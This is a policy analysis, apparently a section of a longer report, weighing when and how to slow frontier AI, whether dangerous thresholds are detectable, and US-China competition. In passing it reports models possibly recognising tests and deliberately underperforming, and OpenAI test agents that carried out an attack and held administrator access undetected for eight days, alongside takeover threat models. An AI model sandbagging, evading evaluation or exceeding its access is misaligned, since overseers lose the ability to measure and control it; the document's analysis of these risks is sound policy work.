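Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, strongly objects to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expects people to quote the paper's surgery comparison as if it were general support for speed. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people may be one part of a reasonable moral view and need not be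 the whole of it. The paper declines to recommend any policy, and it lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as a national security exemption that moves the work from companies to the military.

Nobody knows *r*, and this weakness matters more for policy. As the table shows, the value of *r* makes the difference between launching at once and waiting for decades.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows why this ignorance is a problem for any government that promises safety without much delay. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which 18 months at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a government promises to keep the danger from each of three companies below about 1.6% a month and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous.

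Reducing the danger that much means halving it nearly six times. If companies devoted all their computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. They have 30 months available (the original 18 plus the year of delay), but they also have to develop the model. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule would make it possible to keep both promises.

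Gan describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Companies would spend a year on nothing but safety research. They would then repeat the original 18 months of development, which would take only an eighth of their computing power because they would own four times as much by then. Safety research would get the rest, and customers would get nothing for 30 months. If productivity were 69% of the assumed level, the remaining chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

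All these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's own assumptions. The useful finding is that government can't set a timetable from evidence of danger alone. It also needs evidence of how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

Companies racing each other won't wait as long as they would collectively prefer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each gain a commercial prize by arriving early and ignore most of the danger they create for the others. In this model, a common rule that served the companies' joint interests would lengthen the wait from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. That rule isn't the best timetable for society, because it ignores customers' gains and everyone else's losses. Gan set the strength of the competition to produce the 18-month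 wait, so that figure doesn't test the theory.

### Slowing down early or late

If a country can delay for only about a year, it has to decide when to do so. Bostrom would delay late. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until a company can build superhuman AI and then pause before using it fully. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects the easiest safety gains to come in the first weeks and months of the pause, so the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

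The AI Futures Project also prefers to have extra time late in AI development, except where companies can't protect their models from theft or copying. In that case, spending the time while models are less capable has an advantage, because a rival has less to take. Christiano gives the same reason for stopping early.

Gan finds that early time is worth more under fairly simple assumptions. The value of pausing for a month is roughly

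*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *A* is the total danger still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start of the 18 months, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe. One month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. As development continues, *A* shrinks and *w* grows. After about month 16, a pause makes catastrophe more likely, because the company is holding a very dangerous model and has little further danger to prevent.

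In this example, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence might get it too late for a pause to be useful.

Gan partly determined the size of the benefit in advance by setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power, would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Early pauses do better regardless of that choice, because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its lessons still apply to later models.

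Supporters of a late pause reject both assumptions. Amodei compares early alignment research to studying human psychology in bacteria, claiming that the lessons would not have carried over. Gan tests a version of this in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then, and companies move the computing power freed by the pause into safety work. In this scenario, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is a little after month 9, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

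So even when later research is much better, starting nine months too early loses only 3 percentage points, far less than starting a few months too late can lose. Month 9 is late in calendar time, but progress in the model speeds up so sharply that by then AI has covered less than a fifth of the distance between automating coding and outperforming the best experts.

Bostrom's late pause is safest if a company can keep a superhuman system under control while researchers study it. He recognises that the world may become more dangerous once such systems are close, and recommends a shorter pause in that case. Gan assumes that an unreleased model is dangerous too, which looks more realistic now because the July attack came from agents that OpenAI was only testing.

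Competition is another reason to act before companies have gone far beyond the safe level. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies whose abilities can advance faster than a slowly rising level of safety. In the paper's cautious pattern, a company in the lead moves some way beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Tied companies both pause if they are only slightly beyond the safe level but race if they are far beyond it. The paper assumes that each further step adds no more danger than the last, so companies already in great danger have less reason to stop.

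These models suggest that the best time to slow down is near the start of the period when AI takes over AI research. Today's AI systems might be less useful to study than the ones available then, and by the end of that period a pause could make matters worse. But the calculations leave out politics. Bostrom shares the worry that people would dismiss an early pause as pointless and then refuse a later one.

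Companies could move safety research forward without using any of that year. Gan considers a rule that shifts computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, while development continues at full speed. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. If the chance started at 25%, it would fall to 14%. Most of the shift comes early because research done then protects against more of the danger still to come, and because customers lose computing power while the models are less useful to them.

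## Whether dangerous thresholds can be seen in time

Every timetable for slowing down depends on somebody noticing when the dangerous period begins. Plans built around triggers have the same weakness, since officials can't respond to a trigger if nobody notices it.

### What each threshold measures

Laws and company policies mostly use compute thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold is more direct, because it limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. The AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% a month is one example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares all three types, and the table relies mainly on it.

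| Threshold | When anyone can know | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training starts | The largest training runs | Small, efficient models; it also catches large harmless ones |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | The particular ability that the threshold names | Abilities nobody tested, and how people will use the model |
| Risk | Once someone has estimated the risk | The danger itself, after allowing for safeguards | Whatever the estimate gets wrong, which at present may be a lot |

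The best defence of compute thresholds is that they filter which models need testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, proposes testing every model above the threshold but restricting only those that do badly on the tests. If the first models above the threshold prove harmless, regulators can raise it. Without a filter, they would have to test every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford. Most other filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release. The argument assumes that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That was roughly true in 2024, though o1 was already weakening the pattern.

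Capability thresholds are the most common type in companies' own policies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The forum, an industry body, considers them a compromise because they are closer to the danger than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk thresholds. It also describes a newer type, adopted by Meta, in which the company identifies an outcome it wants to prevent and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable someone to bring it about. The word "uniquely" could allow a company to release a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's model was just as dangerous.

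Koessler and colleagues would use risk to set capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 1% a year. If society will accept an increase of one percentage point, a model may at most double each group's chance, and testers can check whether it helps that much. But if 20 groups are trying, the model may raise each group's chance by only about half. Nobody knows how many groups there are, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them.

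Older industries can rely on better risk estimates. For each plant, British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Two widely spaced thresholds could also be useful for AI, where crossing the first could bring closer inspection and crossing the second could bring restrictions.

### Why tests understate ability

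Testers see what a model did in a test and have to guess what else it could do. Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack in 1% of attempts. If testers try 50 times, they will see no successes about 60% of the time. A criminal who tries 500 times will almost certainly succeed, provided the attempts are independent and failing has few consequences. Testers can run more attempts, but they can't try as many times as everyone who might use the model after release, or foresee the tools those people will connect to it.

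Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its analysis that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. Repeating the same test will not help much if a model deliberately does badly on it.

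Tests also become less useful once a model gets nearly everything right, because a better model has little room to score higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. It also reports that scores can overstate a model's ability when the questions were in its training data. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

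A cautious company can treat an uncertain result as a positive one. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held the second judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

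### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's July 2026 policy provides the clearest recent test of whether anyone can tell when a threshold has been crossed. It sets a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress in the field. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause.

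In August, Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, Benzinga (2026) reported. On September 1, Anthropic still described Mythos 5.1 as well below its human researchers.

A small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4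 when the team included other companies' models.

The best outside investigation yet could not rule out either that Anthropic was well short of its threshold or that it was well past it. According to Cotra, the baselines also differ, because METR compared the year to October 2026 with the year before, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI mattered much.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that the company had crossed it. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026),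 Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

If METR's suspicion about July is correct, the company recognised the change almost four months late and released two more versions of its best model in the meantime. Cotra's arithmetic shows that the overall pace of progress is a late sign of automation, so the delay was not simply a matter of bad faith.

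Capabilities grow through both better methods and more computing power. If better methods provide half the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. If they provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Improving methods three times as fast then requires researchers to work about nine times as fast (three squared). The required speedup in their work rises as the easy ideas run out, and Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

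Staff may well overestimate how much their tools help them, and the calculation depends on its assumptions. But if the calculation is even roughly right, researchers' work speeds up severalfold before the company's measure reaches two. An earlier warning would require observing the work directly, for instance by timing projects that staff do with and without AI.

Some abilities are easier to recognise. A tester can check whether a cyberattack works, whereas nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. OpenAI first warned that its Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its policy. *Path to Astra* explains that by September 1, after more tests, OpenAI had decided that the model did reach that level. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding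 each step.

Sometimes the evidence arrives only after release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February report, agrees that the chance of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Its conclusion rests partly on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research since its release. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a new one.

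### The forecasting record

If tests detect some thresholds late, forecasts may not give a government earlier warning. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI timelines, included his own misses.

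| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
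| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He blames his early errors partly on assuming that progress would settle halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when it actually stayed on the faster one.

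Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now. A government that relied on economic data for warning would therefore have seen almost nothing while AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94%.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described an unusually fast rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. They had expected a score of 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Even though it ran a third too fast, the scenario gives a government far more useful notice than a survey that was 28 years too slow.

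Todd's evidence consists mostly of benchmarks and revenue, because those are what people had made forecasts about. His table has no forecasts of when AI will be able to help make a weapon or escape control. Forecasts about broader abilities are even less reliable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median expert date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys only a year apart. Wording the question differently can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years. These dates are too unstable to determine when a law should take effect, but they may be reason enough to prepare one.

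### Two forecasts and one plan

In November 2026, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel, the host, put Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Erdil himself said "10-20%" over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation, apparently of work in general, is 2040.

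They differ mainly over how far recursive self-improvement could go on the same computers. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence to expect many rounds of improvement before it fizzles out.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the evidence may stay inconclusive. Suppose the first doubling of what AI can do with the same hardware takes six months. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 1.1 times as long, ten take about eight years. But after two doublings, the first path has taken 10.2 months and the second 12.6. Nobody could confidently tell the paths apart at that stage, given how wide METR's range was for a single company. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which slightly favours Kokotajlo but doesn't settle how long later doublings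 would take.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but by Patel's account the two agree that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge and that society needs a plan that makes sense in either case. If a measure helps only when an explosion happens, someone who puts the chance at 50% should want it as long as its benefit in that case is more than twice its cost. At 20%, the benefit must be more than five times the cost. So the two should disagree only about measures whose benefit in an explosion would be between two and five times their cost. Training inspectors would probably exceed that range, while a long halt to development may well fall within it.

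### The speed of law

Developers release new models much faster than governments pass laws. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5.1 on September 1, 84 days later. Fable 5.2 followed after another 69 days (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These were upgrades within one generation, while the full generation from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Fable 5 took about a year.

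| Law | Proposed | Applies from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | April 2021, with general-purpose models added during negotiations | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 51 months, or 63 to enforcement |

At Anthropic's recent pace, a company could release about five versions of its best model between the introduction of a bill like SB 53 and the date it takes effect, and nearly nine during the passage of RAISE. SB 53 was the faster of the two because its drafters could learn from the failure of SB 1047 and asked for much less.

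The comparison overstates the problem for general duties. A requirement to report serious incidents applied to Fable 5.2 as soon as it came out, although legislators had never heard of it. A law that names a particular test or score goes out of date much faster. Even investigators who have a company's cooperation struggle to keep up. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, longer than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

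Governments can move quickly when they already have the power to act. In June, the Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic three days after the company launched Fable 5.

### How much proof to demand

Officials with such a power would still need to know how much evidence justifies using it. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* for "evidence-based" AI policy, in which research informs rules and the rules help produce more research. Stephen Casper and colleagues warned the same year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that demanding proof first can delay rules indefinitely. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades calling for more research into smoking. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and can choose what to publish. Harms that have happened before are also easier to document than harms that haven't, so a high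 standard of proof makes it harder to justify rules against the dangers that the regulation camp fears most.

The objection is right about catastrophes. There is no record of past AI takeovers, and if regulators waited for one, they would never make a rule. But that does not mean suspicion is enough to justify every measure. Sceptics have a fair complaint when someone justifies a ban with thin evidence of danger, and the history of badly aimed rules supports them.

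California tried a middle course. Governor Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in response. They count modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to break a system as evidence, alongside harms already observed. They argue that the science of testing AI is too immature to insist on controlled trials, as medicine can.

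Bommasani and colleagues then recommend rules that would produce the missing evidence. Companies would have to publish information about their safety practices and tests. The law would protect whistleblowers, and outside testers acting in good faith. People could report harms to a system that regulators use to find gaps in their powers. Thresholds could be revised, and the measure itself could be replaced when it stops working. They take no position on any particular bill, but SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, contains much of what they recommend. It leaves out compulsory outside evaluation.

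That omission looks more serious after METR's work at Anthropic. Letting outsiders in produced far better evidence than the company's published tests had. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. That reason is sensible, and publishing everything might speed up the race. Public transparency alone therefore can't supply the evidence, so someone in government has to be able to read the unredacted version.

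Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document that securities law requires before a company sells shares to the public, that it might soon cross its own threshold. Investors had a legal right to hear about important risks, and everyone else learned of this one through the disclosure to investors. A company that wasn't selling shares might have told nobody until its next safety report.

The standard of proof should rise with how burdensome the measure is and how hard it is to undo. A credible possibility of danger is enough to require a report or let an inspector in. Restricting a model for three months should require a test result that someone outside the company has repeated, or the company's refusal to let anyone try. A permanent ban should require stronger evidence than either. This way, an early and doubtful warning still leads to a response, usually a closer look, that makes the next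 decision better informed.

### How early a government can know

Officials could learn about a very large training run months in advance by requiring companies to report it. They can also expect some notice of dangerous hacking ability, probably weeks, if testers get a model before release and the company doesn't use it freely in the meantime. It is harder to tell whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, because nobody can run the real experiment, so testers may often be able to conclude only that the model could have passed the threshold.

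Loss of control and self-accelerating research come with the least warning. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to its software store for eight days before an outage led anyone to investigate. At Anthropic, confirmation may have come four months after the fact. Forecasts can't make up for such late detection. A government could have learned from them in 2025 that something like this was likely within a few years, but they were far too imprecise to identify the quarter.

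For hacking and weapons, a government with trained testers and legal authority could reasonably wait to impose its strictest measures until a test shows they are needed. For automated research, waiting for a confirmed result probably means acting late. The government should set a low trigger there and treat an unclear result as reaching it, as long as the first response imposes little burden and expires automatically. A false alarm might then put a company's research under supervision for a few weeks, which is tolerable when the alternative is not learning that the threshold was crossed until the next year's measurements.

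## Whether rules at home only help rivals abroad

A government can supervise only the companies within its reach. Opponents of regulation argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, someone will still build the dangerous system, only a little later and under a government that never agreed to the rules. Amodei uses a version of this argument to reject a pause.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, makes one of the most careful versions of this argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He does not object to rules on how hospitals, lenders or police forces use AI, since a country can enforce those at home. He considers developing more capable systems different, because researchers publish their methods, anyone can rent computing power, and no single country can decide what abilities exist in the world.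 He thinks three problems defeat most attempts to restrain development.

One problem is verification. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and measure their uranium. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a country that vaccinated its own people against an unusual disease would attract notice. Koonin thinks AI leaves no such traces. A data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather, and people can copy a finished model in seconds.

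Another obstacle to a treaty is self-interest. Koonin points to climate agreements, which countries signed and then abandoned or quietly weakened once the costs became clear. The temptation to cheat would be stronger with AI because it also brings military power. Outsiders could see whether a democracy was complying but not whether an authoritarian state was, so a treaty might restrain only the countries its supporters were least worried about.

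The last is that AI does so much good. Unlike a country that gives up nuclear weapons, one that gives up better AI loses cancer diagnoses, new drugs and higher crop yields. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to press their governments to resume AI development.

He concludes that slowing Western development without slowing anyone else's would be "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He would still require AI companies to keep records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents, and to let a government body see those records in confidence and demand fixes. He objects to approvals and pauses, so his argument doesn't count against the lighter half of the regulation camp's programme.

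Koonin overstates the verification problem. He says a bedroom can now be a laboratory, which is true for someone running or adapting an existing model. But training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which is a large part of why the big AI companies will spend about $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026. He also thinks a company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad, but it would still need those chips, and the US government controls their export.

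The self-interest problem is harder to answer because it depends on what leaders believe. Cheating on a climate agreement lets a country keep the benefit while sharing the harm with everyone, but a country that loses control of its own AI is among the first victims. If leaders in Beijing and Washington both thought they were likely to lose control, caution would be in their own interest, though at present neither government acts as if it believes this.

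Even if Koonin is right about all three problems, American restraint is a mistake only if China is close behind, would not slow down too, and would make the world more dangerous by developing more advanced AI first.

### How close China is

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips, so the average AI chip elsewhere is about twice as powerful as the average one in China. Epoch AI attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker chip models. It worked mainly from customs records, relying on the fact that manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so it may undercount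 chips later smuggled into China.

The lead in models is much smaller. In August the AI Futures Project put it at four to eight months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the best American model's lead on a popular leaderboard fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU figure exaggerates the convergence, because the best models were scoring near the test's ceiling by then.

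A country with seven times as much computing power as its rival has a shorter lead than one might expect, partly because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. On that trend alone, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in about 21 months, or sooner if it kept buying chips.

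Copying probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), and they use methods that American researchers discovered. The AI Futures Project thinks that if American companies stopped developing new models, China would need about a year to catch up, rather than four to eight months, because it would have no newer American models to distil and fewer new methods to borrow or steal. Slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, though not by as much.

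These estimates suggest how long America could delay its own development before China catches up. The middle of the range is a lead of six months. If China takes a year to cover those six months without American help, it is moving at half its present speed. We assume that China's speed falls in proportion as America slows. If America then goes at half speed, China goes at three quarters, and the lead lasts 24 months. America makes 12 months of progress in that time, so it has delayed its development by a year. A complete halt also allows a year's delay, all at once. Without the copying effect, the total delay would be only six months, whether America slowed or stopped.

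In simulation, a 60-day wait between generations of AI caused a delay of 126 days, which would use about a third of the larger budget or more than two thirds of the smaller one. America would have to leave part of either budget unused to finish ahead. The larger budget is based on the judgement of one group, which favours slowing down. Scher and colleagues, who want a much longer halt, think an American pause would gain only about six months.

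Many of the proposed rules would use hardly any of this budget. If a government tests a finished model before its release, the company's researchers can go on working, and Chinese companies have to wait longer to distil it. The harm to the company is commercial. After the June order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and promised customers access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Chinese open models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, and its users care about price, so these figures are weak evidence of ability. But a company that loses customers has less money for chips. The June order was unusually alarming to foreigners,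 though, because it singled them out, which an ordinary safety test wouldn't do.

People who want America to stay ahead disagree about whether export controls have helped. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the computing lead to American and allied innovation and to the controls that protect it. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap in models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that the controls pushed China to build cheaper systems of its own. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its best-known model on H800 chips, which American rules restricted. Nobody can observe how close China would be if it had been able to buy everything it wanted. The controls seem to have preserved the gap in computing power. That gap matters more if AI systems take over AI research, because whoever has more chips can run more of those systems.

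### Whether China would slow down too

China already regulates AI, in some respects more strictly than the US government does. It introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Before offering a model to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration, and it must display the filing number on its product. Companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that if Americans were waiting for China to reciprocate their caution, "the reciprocity had already been there".

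That goes too far, because the Chinese rules are mostly rules about use, in Koonin's sense, and much of their purpose is political censorship. They apply when a company offers a service to the public, so they would not obviously cover a model that OpenAI had no plan to release, like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. But they do show that review before release does not have to cripple an AI industry.

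Beijing has also loosened its rules to help its companies. Abiri notes that the 2023 draft would have required every generative AI service to get a licence and produce truthful output. The final version dropped both requirements but kept the security assessments and the duty to follow "core socialist values".

Graylin and Rosenwasser's best evidence that China isn't rushing to reach superintelligence is that Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed limited sales, even though the chip was better than anything they could get at home. A government desperate to get there first would have taken the chips. But a government preparing for a long contest might also refuse them to build up its own chipmakers, so the decision doesn't show that China would join a slowdown. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers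 competing along other lines of progress, partly because of shortages and partly because of government policy.

Each government's suspicions also reinforce the other's. American officials cite China as a reason not to accept limits, while Chinese leaders call AI a strategic technology and warn against any international framework that might contain China's progress. So far this has led to agreements with little in them. Abiri points out that the only binding commitment governments made at the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, was to meet again.

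The AI Futures Project suggests that China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to be safe, but there is little evidence for this. The group's fallback, speeding up again if China gets close, is more convincing, though American officials would have to measure Chinese progress accurately and act before the lead was gone.

### Whether being first is safer

A lead in AI is worth little if someone can steal the models. Christiano told Patel he worries about theft because companies might see their own models going wrong and be unable to slow down, since China would have the same models.

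Theft can erase a one-year lead overnight. The damage depends partly on what the thief takes. Stolen weights would let China run the model, though on far fewer chips. Stolen research methods would also let it build the next model, and they are harder to protect because they are in people's heads. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had studied for their first degree in China. Companies can't stop researchers from taking what they know to a new job. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that foreigners make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at some leading labs. If so, excluding them would do more harm than good.

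The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government. If so, racing ahead might give China more powerful systems soon after American companies finish them. Slowing work on capabilities while improving security as fast as possible could leave America with a longer lead when it matters most. This is the best answer to the claim that any slowdown helps China, but it holds only if companies use the time to improve their security.

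Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, attacks the idea of racing more broadly. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop safety rules until it has won. In his view, this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules cause a meaningful delay, and that arriving first brings more security than the rush takes away.

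His argument about lasting leads is the strongest. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up its safeguards gets a few months' advantage and still faces the dangers. A supporter of racing can answer that a few months might be decisive once AI is improving itself, because a small lead could then grow quickly. That is possible, but Christiano and the AI Futures Project think haste is most dangerous in that situation.

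Abiri is less convincing when he argues that rules don't slow companies down. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which has often had small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged invention. Testing and reporting duties may well have similar effects, but waiting periods and limits on computing power are designed to slow companies down.

He expects AI to bring cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons in the medium term, and systems that nobody can control in the long term. In each case, he argues, an AI industry without safeguards arms a country's enemies as well as the country itself. His argument relies on AI spreading quickly, but that also weakens the rules he wants. If a Chinese company gives away an equally capable model six months later without safeguards, American safeguards have only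 delayed the danger by six months. The delay may be worthwhile if hospitals and power companies use it to protect themselves. Koonin would fund that kind of defence from the start.

Being first matters a great deal for safety if the main danger is what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI, but much less if the main danger is that nobody can control the system. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that America would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

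Suppose that slowing down lowers the chance of losing control of AI by *d* and raises the chance that China leads by *e*, and that a Chinese lead would be *h* times as bad as losing control. Slowing down is then worthwhile if

*d* > *e* × *h*.

In the AI Futures Project's example, pacing lowers the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40%, so *d* is 0.35. Even if pacing also raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 50 percentage points, it would be worthwhile unless that lead were at least 70% as bad as losing control. With the same 50-point increase, someone who thinks pacing would lower the chance of takeover only from 2% to 1% should reject it if a Chinese lead would be more than 2% as bad. The calculation is too favorable to pacing in one way, because if China took the lead and raced just as carelessly, its own systems might escape control, which would make *d* smaller. A slowdown could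 therefore give a reckless rival the lead without doing much to prevent takeover, which is why most of its supporters want China to agree to one too.

### What an agreement would take

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes between checks that one country can carry out alone and checks that need the other's cooperation. A country can watch for large data centres and follow chip shipments by itself. It needs permission to put an inspector in the building. The proposals below rely on the two kinds to very different degrees.

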